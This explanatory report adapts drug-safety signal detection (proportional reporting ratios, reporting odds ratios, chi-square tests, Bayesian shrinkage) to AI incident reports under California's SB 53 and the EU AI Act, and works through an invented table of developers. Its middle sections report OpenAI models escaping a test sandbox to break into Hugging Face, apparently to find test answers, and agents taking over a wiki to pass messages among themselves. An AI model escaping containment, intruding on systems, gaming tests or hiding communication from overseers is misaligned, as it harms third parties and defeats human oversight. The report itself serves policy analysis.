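# Statistical signal detection in pooled AI incident reports: disproportionality analysis and hierarchical models

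## Incident reports, signals and how many AI reports exist

Statistical signal detection means searching a collection of incident reports for harms that are reported more often with one product than with others. Drug safety agencies developed the practice over several decades to find side effects that clinical trials had missed. Regulators in California and the European Union now collect reports of AI incidents, and they could search them in the same way for harms reported unusually often for one developer or model. How well this works depends on how many reports exist, how many companies they come from and who may read them.

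### Reports without a denominator

A spontaneous report is one that someone submits because they noticed or suspected harm. After the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, governments set up offices where doctors could report medicines they suspected of causing harm. Patients and manufacturers now report too, but nobody reports the patients who took the same medicine without problems.

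The resulting database has numerators and no denominators. Suppose it holds 40 reports of liver injury for one drug. If 4,000 people took the drug, that is one report for every hundred users; if four million did, it is one for every hundred thousand. Sales figures can narrow the gap, but a second unknown remains, which is the fraction of injuries that anybody reports. That fraction is usually small, and it moves. Doctors tend to report more about new medicines than old ones, and a newspaper story or a lawsuit can bring in a wave of reports about things that happened years earlier. In rough terms,

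reports of a harm = users × risk per user × chance that someone reports it,

and the database contains only the left-hand side.

Drug agencies get around this by comparing shares of reports instead of rates of harm. Suppose the 40 liver reports are among 400 reports of all kinds for the drug, a share of 10%, while liver injury makes up 1% of the reports for all other drugs. Doubling the number of users would double both the 40 and the 400, leaving the share at 10%. Doubling the chance that a harm is reported would have the same effect, provided it doubled for every kind of harm. Both unknowns cancel, so the comparison describes only the mix of reported harms. Liver injury's share of reports is ten times as large for this drug as for the others. Statisticians call this comparison disproportionality analysis, and the ratio of ten is its simplest measure, the proportional reporting ratio.

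Comparing shares to get this cancellation has two drawbacks. If a news story about liver injury prompts doctors to report that harm in particular, its share of reports rises even though nobody's risk has changed. Shares are also relative, so a drug that caused five times as much of every harm as its rivals would have an ordinary mix of reports and show no disproportion.

An unusually high share can be a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify checking. A signal does not prove that the product caused the harm. An agency that finds one reads the individual reports, looks for other explanations (perhaps doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people whose livers are already failing) and may commission a study with a proper denominator.

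For AI, the developer or model corresponds to the drug, and the kind of harm to the side effect. Exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, could be measured in users, queries or hours of work by an autonomous agent. Developers hold most of those figures, so an outside analyst of AI incidents, like a drug agency, has little besides reports to work with.

### What an analyst could pool in late 2026

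Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists only China and the European Union as having adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's mandate took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws too. There are also public catalogues of incidents, which rely mostly on news coverage.

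| Source | Who files | Threshold | Who can read the reports | Public count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; members of the public may | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | State officials | None |
| New York and Illinois | Frontier developers | Similar in design to California's | State officials | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None; press accounts point to one or two filings |
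| AI Incident Database | Anyone; editors select | Harm or near-harm involving AI | Everyone | Over 1,000 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software gathers news stories | Classification as an incident or hazard | Everyone | Entries are public, but several can cover one event |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, places its duty on frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", and the Act recognizes four kinds:

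- someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior.

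A California State Assembly bill analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold that few events of any kind meet.

Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include a standard category of harm, which an analyst would need to build a table, or a measure of use, which an analyst would need to calculate a rate.

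These reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The number of filings is not public either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local, reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Bauer-Kahan added that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether California has received any reports or, if it has received none, whether that is because no incident qualified or because developers did not report.

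The first official figure is due from California's Office of Emergency Services, which must produce a report with anonymized and aggregated information every year from 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives that date for the first one. The report will leave out most of what signal detection needs. Without developers' names, nobody outside the agency can build the table of developers against harms that every disproportionality method starts from. Nor can outsiders match a California report to a filing in Brussels or a news story, so an event that appears in all three places would look like three events. The annual total will cover incidents the agency has reviewed since its previous report, so a slow review could move an incident into a later year. The total also depends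 on how many public reports the agency's staff choose to review, since they are only required to review those from developers.

The summary must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. So few companies are subject to the law that even a breakdown by type of harm might identify one of them, which gives the agency a reason to aggregate coarsely. The agency's own staff hold the full reports and face none of these obstacles, so at least in the near term, only the state could do signal detection on California's reports.

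One clause could further reduce the number of reports the state receives. It lets the agency designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent to SB 53. A developer that follows the designated document then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, even if the document doesn't require any report to California. A drop in the state's numbers after such a designation would reflect where developers send reports, not how often incidents happen.

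New York and Illinois add two more sets of incident reports that outsiders cannot read. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the elements of all three states' laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the two newer frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set a start date of 1 January 2027. Neither state has a public count of filings. Because the same few companies operate in all three states, one incident could produce three reports, and adding the states' totals would count it three times.

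### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models. The firm adds that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

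The Act's definition of a serious incident covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The threshold is lower than California's, since property damage can qualify without reaching a billion dollars. The definition is also vaguer, and DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or loosely described. Two developers with identical incidents could interpret it differently and file different numbers of reports, and the more scrupulous company would look worse in a table of report counts.

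A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for companies that sign it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The same article dates the Commission's power to fine these providers to August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that once saw little risk in not reporting may report more freely after that date, and its count would rise even if its models behaved the same.

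A separate duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It was planned to start in August 2026, and the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for it. The EU's timetable for high-risk systems has since slipped. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for a related duty, the fundamental rights assessment. Reports under Article 73 may therefore not be arriving yet.

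The Commission has published no count of Article 55 filings. It may not know how many incidents there have been, since, according to Uuk, it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many had happened and where the EU was affected.

### The Hugging Face incident in each system

An event from July 2026 shows what each system records. OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They apparently chose it because they reasoned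 that it might store the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

California received no mandatory report because its law did not require one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to KQED, SB 53 covers only events that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion matters a good deal for the data because developers test their most capable models for dangerous behavior before release, and many of the occasions on which such behavior would first appear therefore go unreported under the law.

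In the EU, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission before going public, according to Foo's Reuters report of 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models intruded into three companies' systems. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office as an incident, though it is disputed whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judge that the hack was reportable but that future ones may not be. Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said, as The Next Web notes, that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, calls on the Commission to clarify how the rules treat incidents that arise before a model reaches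 the market, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same uncertainty. Until this is settled, a developer with no reports in the EU's files may have had no incidents, or may have concluded that it was not legally required to report them.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories and uses AI to summarize them. This monitor overcounts the hack, with at least four entries that cover it. The first, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), appeared on 21 July and records that no customer data was stolen. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) appeared a week later and mentions four further platforms and the removal of data. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent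 Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) followed in August, prompted by a pause in OpenAI's testing. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) appeared a few days later and combines the hack with incidents at Meta and Anthropic. The same hack therefore counts as zero mandatory reports in California, one in Brussels and at least four entries in the monitor.

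Editors of the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, try to avoid such duplication by grouping news reports about the same event under one numbered incident. With more than 1,000 incidents, the database is large enough for a table of developers against harms. However, journalists write more about famous companies and strange failures, so the database over-represents both.

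Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported another of its 2026 incidents, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and left roughly 18,000 posts there, largely to pass messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed a filing on the wiki but would not give its date. PYMNTS also cites Reuters for the confirmation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, dated 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The confirmation is stronger evidence because it comes from a named spokesperson, although the two outlets count as one source because both rely on Reuters. Euractiv's article is mainly about a third episode, in which outside researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted a software registry called RubyGems in May. The Commission knew of that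 episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report.

Outside researchers also found the wiki takeover, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had made public. An incident must be detected before any legal reporting threshold can apply, and detection is uneven. When KQED wrote about the hack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, though Meta has disclosed incidents since. A company with no entries may have safer models, weaker monitoring or less willingness to disclose incidents, and counts alone are not enough to tell which.

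Reporting thresholds may also change. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to two August reports (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If lawmakers lower the threshold, the number of incident reports will jump in the month the change takes effect, and an analyst who compares the periods before and after will find an increase caused by the change in the law.

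### The distance from drug safety

VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected drug reactions, and the US Food and Drug Administration's database each hold tens of millions of reports. The FDA's database receives more than a million new ones each year. Both cover thousands of medicines from many manufacturers. To check whether liver injury is reported unusually often for one drug, an analyst compares that drug's reports with all the others in the database, and a change in any single company's reporting habits barely affects that comparison group.

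Public evidence of mandatory AI reports amounts to one or two filings in Europe, all from OpenAI, and none in the American states. OpenAI's share of reports that involve unauthorized access can be calculated, but there is nothing to compare it with because no reports from other developers are publicly known. The AI Office's files may be fuller than the press accounts, since Anthropic at least briefed the Commission. But if only a handful of companies filed a few reports each, one company's decision could still completely change the comparison group. It is unclear which of the drug agencies' methods, and which hierarchical models that pool information across small groups, still give a meaningful answer with so little data.

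## Setting up the table and computing reporting ratios

Disproportionality analysis starts from a table with a row for each product, a column for each kind of harm and a count of reports in every cell. Drug agencies take their rows from the medicines on the market and their columns from MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms. AI regulators have not yet agreed on a list of products or harms, so an analyst has to choose both before calculating anything. When there are only a few dozen reports, those choices can determine whether the method flags a developer.

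In this invented example, a regulator has 60 incident reports from five developers, A to E, and has sorted them into five types of event. One type, event X, is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to a computer system.

| Developer | Event X | Other four event types | All reports | Event X's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 22 | 24 | 8% |
| B | 2 | 13 | 15 | 13% |
| C | 5 | 4 | 9 | 56% |
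| D | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14% |
| E | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 | 17% |

Sixty reports is far more than the number of publicly known mandatory AI filings, but very few by drug safety standards. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the field's methods, puts the lower limit for a small database at 500 reports.

### Developers, model families or versions

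A row can stand for a developer, a family of related models or a single version of one model. Developers are the easiest to identify because a report may not name the model. California's law, for example, doesn't require it to. Developers are also required to file the reports, and a regulator can question them.

Finer rows can help because the fault may lie in one release. A developer's row mixes that release with sound ones, which can dilute the pattern or spread suspicion too widely. Drug analysts face the same choice between a class of drugs and its members. Watanabe, Nagura and colleagues (2025), in *Disproportionality analysis of biliary adverse events associated with fibrates*, looked for gallbladder problems among reports on fibrates, a class of drugs that lower blood fats. In Japanese data, the class as a whole and two of its members showed a clear disproportion, but the third member,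 bezafibrate, did not. Someone who had looked only at the class would have suspected all three. Differences in reporting habits should also matter less when analysts compare versions of one developer's AI model, because the same company monitors and reports on all of them.

Using finer rows spreads the same reports over more cells, though. Five developers and five event types make 25 cells, with an average of 2.4 reports in each. If every developer had three model versions, the same 60 reports would be spread over 75 cells, an average of 0.8 in each. In the American data that Watanabe and colleagues also used, the newer drug pemafibrate appeared in only three relevant drug-event pairs. The simple ratios flagged it, while a measure that corrects for small counts did not. For a table as small as the invented one, it is sensible to start with one row per developer, as long as the analyst records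 the model version wherever a report includes it and can check it after a flag.

Several companies may also be involved in one incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third public catalogue. They separately recorded the provider (who offered the system under its own name), the deployer (who used it in that incident) and the upstream provider (who supplied the component that failed). If a bank's chatbot runs on C's model and the model fails, C is the upstream provider, and an analyst who wants to compare models should put the incident in C's row. The researchers assigned these roles themselves from news articles because the databases' own labels follow other definitions. For example, the AI Incident Database lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside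 Meta.

### How broad an event should be

Broad event types put more reports in each column but mix harms that may have different causes. Narrow types separate those harms but leave few reports in each cell. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) notes that the second-finest level of MedDRA has worked well for routine screening. It also allows analysts to merge terms that are effectively synonyms, meaning that someone reporting a single case would not necessarily know which to pick without a specialist's evaluation. "Escaped a test environment" and "gained unauthorized access" might well qualify, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did both.

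Category width can change a result a great deal. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had mentioned, in their filings with the US securities regulator, the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. When they sorted harms into 24 types, companies had missed 98% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. When they sorted the same incidents into seven broader domains and used the same filings, the figure fell to 58%.

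Event X would not fit neatly into any one of those 24 types. Under the researchers' coding rules, a break-in by a person using AI counts as misuse, while a break-in by an agent acting on its own counts as a system failure. An analyst needs a written rule like this before looking at the counts, because anyone who has already noticed C's intrusions can define event X to fit them and so produce a signal. Even a good rule leaves some borderline cases. The two language models that coded the incidents reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 to 0.90 on risk type. The remaining disagreements would barely affect a table of thousands of reports, but C's row has only nine, so each report makes up a ninth of it.

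### Incidents or filings

Several reports can describe the same incident, and a single report can cover many incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 3,000 reports for just over 750 incidents, about four each. The main reason to count incidents instead of reports is that the statistical tests below treat every report as separate evidence. The invented table assumes that each report describes a different incident.

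Drug analysts first remove duplicate reports, which are common. *Real-world pharmacovigilance investigation of imipenem/cilastatin* started with 19.4 million reports from the US Food and Drug Administration's database and was left with 16.4 million. No method finds every duplicate, and those that remain can inflate some ratios or hide others, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. For AI incidents, *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links each new report to incidents already in the database.

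Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins is harder than spotting copies. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefits fraud against many families. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between treating that scandal as a single incident and treating each family's harm as its own. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how much this choice can affect the count. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries covered large numbers of people.

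For signal detection, a reasonable rule is to count each episode involving the same system once and record the number of people or machines affected in a separate column. When unsure whether two records described the same incident, Allmendinger and colleagues kept them separate to avoid erasing a real incident, even if that left some duplicates. In a table of 60 reports, however, duplicates are the more serious worry, because one or two can create a signal. The analyst can calculate the ratios with the doubtful records merged and again with them separate.

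### Which reports form the comparator

The usual comparator is every report in the database that does not involve the product being assessed, which for C means the other 51 reports. According to the European Medicines Agency, this choice assumes that the comparator contains a diverse selection of products, most of them unconnected with the event, so that the event's share of their reports reflects its background level. A database covering thousands of medicines comes close to meeting that assumption. Here the comparator covers only four companies, and A and B filed 39 of the 51 reports.

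An analyst can narrow the comparator to similar developers, for instance others that build autonomous agents. *Comparative Reporting Patterns of Rabeprazole and Other Proton Pump Inhibitors in EudraVigilance* compares one stomach drug directly with another, leaving out every other medicine in the European database. But a close comparator can hide a real problem. If several cancer drugs damage the heart, comparing one of them only with the others makes its heart reports look ordinary. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore recommends starting with the full database and using narrower comparators as a check.

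For AI, "the full database" should still mean reports collected under the same rules over the same period. Adding public catalogues to a regulator's filings would enlarge the comparator but change its mix of harms. In the pool that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled, failures of AI systems themselves made up 13% of all incidents, but 30% of those that could be matched to companies that file with the US securities regulator. The full pool contains thousands of cases of deliberate misuse, such as scams and deepfakes, many of which name no company. Comparing the listed companies with the whole pool would therefore make system failures look more than twice as common among their incidents, largely because of the misuse cases in the pool.

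### From counts to ratios

With these choices made, everything the simple methods need for developer C and event X fits in four cells.

| | Event X | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer C | a = 5 | b = 4 | 9 |
| Other developers | c = 5 | d = 46 | 51 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides event X's share of C's reports by its share of everyone else's:

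PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (5/9) ÷ (5/51) = 5.67

A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so analysts work out its uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the PRR's natural logarithm is

√(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)) = √(1/5 − 1/9 + 1/5 − 1/51) = 0.519

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 1.017, and e^1.017 is 2.77. Dividing and multiplying 5.67 by 2.77 gives a 95% interval of about 2.05 to 15.7. The interval is wide because a and c are both only 5, and more reports of other kinds would not narrow it.

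The reporting odds ratio (ROR) makes the same comparison with odds:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (5 × 46) / (4 × 5) = 11.5

*Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* gives the ROR's standard error on the log scale as √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d). Here it is 0.820, which gives a 95% interval for the ROR of about 2.3 to 57. In drug databases the two ratios are usually almost equal, because any one event makes up a small share of a drug's reports. Watanabe and colleagues, for example, found a PRR of 3.71 and an ROR of 3.74 for fibrates. In the invented data the ROR is twice the PRR, because event X makes up more than half of C's reports.

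A third way to express the same pattern is to compare the observed count, O, with the count one would expect if developer and event were unrelated:

E = (C's total × event X's total) / all reports = (9 × 10) / 60 = 1.5

C has five reports where 1.5 would be expected, so O/E is 3.33. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* uses the name relative reporting ratio for this figure. It is lower than the PRR because the expected count includes C's own reports, and C supplied half of all the reports of event X. In a database of millions, one product seldom makes that much difference. (The Bayesian measures that correct ratios for small counts pull the figure down further, to 2.75 on one common formula.)

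A chi-square test measures how far all four cells lie from their expected counts, which are 1.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 42.5. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 3.5. Yates's correction takes 0.5 off each difference, because real counts move in whole steps while the chi-square distribution is smooth. Squaring the remaining 3 and dividing by each expected count gives

χ² = 9/1.5 + 9/7.5 + 9/8.5 + 9/42.5 = 8.5

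The cell with an expected count of 1.5 contributes 6.0, most of that total. The chi-square test is only approximate when expected counts are this small, and Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation.

### Applying the Evans criteria

The best-known rule for flagging a pair comes from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. It requires a PRR of at least 2, a chi-square of at least 4 and at least three reports. A chi-square of 4 or more would arise by chance in just under 5% of single comparisons, but an analyst who scans all 25 cells makes 25 comparisons, so the chance of at least one false flag is higher. Developer C and event X are flagged because they meet all three criteria, with a PRR of 5.67, a chi-square of 8.5 and five reports.

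Evans and colleagues tried the rule on 15 drugs newly marketed in Britain, and it produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the disease under treatment, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The 70% figure is reassuring because it means that most signals were real side effects. But the researchers had chosen the new drugs with the most reports and could check the signals against lists of known side effects, whereas an AI regulator with 60 reports has neither that much data nor such a list.

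The European Medicines Agency reports that requiring only the lower end of the interval to exceed a threshold worked better than also setting a minimum for the ratio. It also found that the choice of thresholds affects performance much more than the choice between PRR, ROR and similar measures. The lower end of C's interval is just above 2, so it exceeds both the usual threshold of 1 and the stricter threshold of 2 that Watanabe and colleagues applied to the PRR.

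Small, defensible changes to the table's set-up can remove the flag, despite the size of the ratio.

| Set-up | a, b, c, d | PRR | Chi-square | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 5, 4, 5, 46 | 5.7 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Two of C's event X reports moved to another event type | 3, 6, 5, 46 | 3.4 | 1.9 | No |
| Three of C's event X reports merged into one incident | 3, 4, 5, 46 | 4.4 | 3.2 | No |
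| Event X split in two; larger half, with three reports from C and three from others | 3, 6, 3, 48 | 5.7 | 3.7 | No |
| C split into three versions; one with two event X reports out of three | 2, 1, 8, 49 | 4.8 | 2.5 | No |
| Comparator limited to A and B | 5, 4, 4, 35 | 5.4 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Comparator limited to D | 5, 4, 1, 6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | No |

The PRR stays well above 2 in every row. The flag disappears because too few reports remain to pass the chi-square test or meet the three-report minimum, so an unflagged pair in a table this small is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An analyst who tries several set-ups and publishes only one can also choose whether the pair is flagged. It is safest to choose the main set-up in advance and publish the alternatives beside it.

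### Why a PRR is not a relative risk

The PRR compares only shares of reports, so a PRR of 5.67 does not mean that C's agents are 5.67 times as likely to break into something. That claim would require a relative risk, which compares how often the harm occurs per unit of use.

The connection between them is easiest to see by imagining that the analyst knew how much people used each developer's models. Let R(X) be C's reports of event X per unit of use, divided by the other developers' reports of event X per unit of use. Let R(all) be the same ratio for reports of every kind. The amounts of use cancel, which leaves

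PRR = R(X) / R(all)

R(X) is the relative risk multiplied by a second ratio, the probability that an occurrence of event X leads to a report at C divided by the same probability elsewhere. The PRR therefore approximates the relative risk under two conditions. First, any difference in how readily the developers detect and report harm must be the same for all kinds of harm. Second, C's models must produce about as many reportable harms in total, per unit of use, as everyone else's.

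The second condition is a problem because event X is part of the total. If C's models cause more intrusions but are otherwise average, their total is higher too, and the PRR understates the relative risk. The ROR avoids this by dividing R(X) by the ratio for all other events. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) explains the difference by treating the database as a case-control study. Reports of event X are the cases, and the other reports are controls, used to estimate each product's share of use. C has four of the 50 controls, which implies 8% of all use, yet it has half of the cases. If the controls accurately reflect use, the relative risk is 11.5, about twice the PRR of 5.67.

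That is a lot to assume when C's share of use is estimated from four reports. Suppose C actually had eight other incidents but judged four of them too minor to report. With all eight in the table, the ROR would be 5.75 and the PRR 3.9. A developer that reports intrusions carefully but neglects to report other incidents will look worse on intrusions than one that reports everything. The case-control view at least helps us decide what to check. Controls should be events that C's models are no more likely to cause than other developers' models, so a data leak that resulted from an intrusion would be a poor control.

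Experience with drugs gives little reason to expect the conditions to hold. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites studies that found only weak to moderate correlations between disproportionality and relative risks measured in other ways. It advises against using the ratios to rank drugs, which would require equal overall reporting rates and no differences in what gets reported. Neither requirement is likely to hold for AI developers, who differ in how they monitor their models and how they interpret vague legal definitions. C's result therefore means only that event X makes up 5.67 times as large a share of C's reports as of the other developers' reports.

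### Cells with no reports

Small tables contain many zeros, and a zero causes a different problem in each cell of the 2×2 table. Developer E has no reports of event X, so a is 0 and both ratios are 0. The intervals can't be computed because their formulas contain 1/a. E filed only five reports and its expected count for event X is 0.83, so a count of zero is unsurprising and does not show a good safety record.

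If b is 0, the ROR is infinite but the PRR can still be finite. For example, if developer C had filed only its five event X reports, its PRR would be 10.2 and its ROR would be infinite. This could easily happen under a law whose reporting threshold covers little besides intrusions. If c is 0, because no other developer has reported the event, both ratios are infinite.

The usual fix is to add 0.5 to all four cells. For E this gives an ROR of 0.39 with an interval from 0.02 to 7.7, which is too wide to tell us much. For C it changes little, lowering the PRR from 5.67 to 5.2 and the ROR from 11.5 to 10.3. The fix works badly when c is 0. Suppose C still had five reports of event X, but none of the 51 reports not about C involved X. Adding 0.5 to each cell would give a PRR of 57, and adding 0.1 would give 284, so the result would depend more on the constant than on the reports.

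Analysts can also skip cells with fewer than three reports of the event, as the Evans criteria do. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* follows this rule. Every cell in its main analysis held at least three reports, so that analysis needed no correction. The rule removes cells where a is 0, but zeros in b or c can still cause problems.

The ratio of observed to expected reports (O/E) works better because it stays finite whenever anyone has reported the event. In the example where only C has reported event X, the expected count is 9 × 5 / 60 = 0.75, and O/E is 6.7. This is the highest value C could reach, since O/E cannot exceed the total number of reports divided by the developer's own, or 60/9. A developer that filed half the reports in a database could therefore not score above 2.

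No correction helps when only one developer has filed any reports, as the public evidence suggests is the case for the EU's general-purpose AI reports. Both c and d are then 0. Adding 0.5 to each would make event X appear to account for 50% of the other developers' reports, but that figure comes entirely from the correction.

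## Bayesian measures that correct ratios for small counts

The ratio of observed to expected reports (O/E) stays finite in cases where other ratios do not, but it is unreliable when the expected count is a fraction of one report. Suppose one model version accounts for three of the invented table's 60 reports and a narrow event type accounts for two. The expected count is 3 × 2 / 60 = 0.1. Because the observed count must be 0, 1 or 2, O/E can only be 0, 10 or 20. Even if the version and the event are unrelated, there is roughly a 10% chance of at least one report. An analyst who checked a hundred such cells would find about ten with a ratio of 10 or more by chance alone.

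Drug databases contain many such cells. Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, put the number of possible drug-reaction pairs in the World Health Organization's database at about 30 million. Around 600,000 of them had occurred, with a median of two reports each. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, give the example of one report where 0.01 were expected, an O/E of 100.

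Statisticians developed two Bayesian measures, the information component (IC) and the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), to correct ratios that are unstable because counts are small. Both move the ratio toward 1, the value for no association, and move it further when there is less data. This is called shrinkage.

### The gamma-Poisson model

The IC treats each cell as having an unknown true ratio, λ. If λ is 1, the developer and the event are unrelated. If λ is 3, then in the long run the event appears among the developer's reports three times as often as expected, although yearly counts will scatter around that level.

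A Poisson distribution describes the scatter. It gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently and only their average is known. Here the average is λE, so

P(O | λ) = (λE)^O × e^(−λE) / O!

Reports that arrive in clusters, such as several caused by one faulty release, break the independence assumption and make the resulting interval too narrow.

The analyst also needs a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each value of λ is before anyone looks at the cell. The IC uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive numbers with two settings called shape and rate. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. Setting both to 0.5 gives a mean of 1 and a density proportional to

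λ^(−0.5) × e^(−0.5λ)

This prior is fairly loose. It puts the chance that λ exceeds 1 at 32% and the chance that λ exceeds 4 at 5%.

Multiplying the prior by the Poisson probability, and dropping everything that does not involve λ, gives

λ^(O − 0.5) × e^(−(E + 0.5)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape O + 0.5 and rate E + 0.5. It is the posterior, which describes what the analyst should believe about λ after seeing the count. Its mean is (O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5), and the IC is the base-2 logarithm of that mean:

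IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. Developer C has five reports of event X against an expected 1.5, so the posterior mean is 5.5 / 2 = 2.75 and the IC is 1.46.

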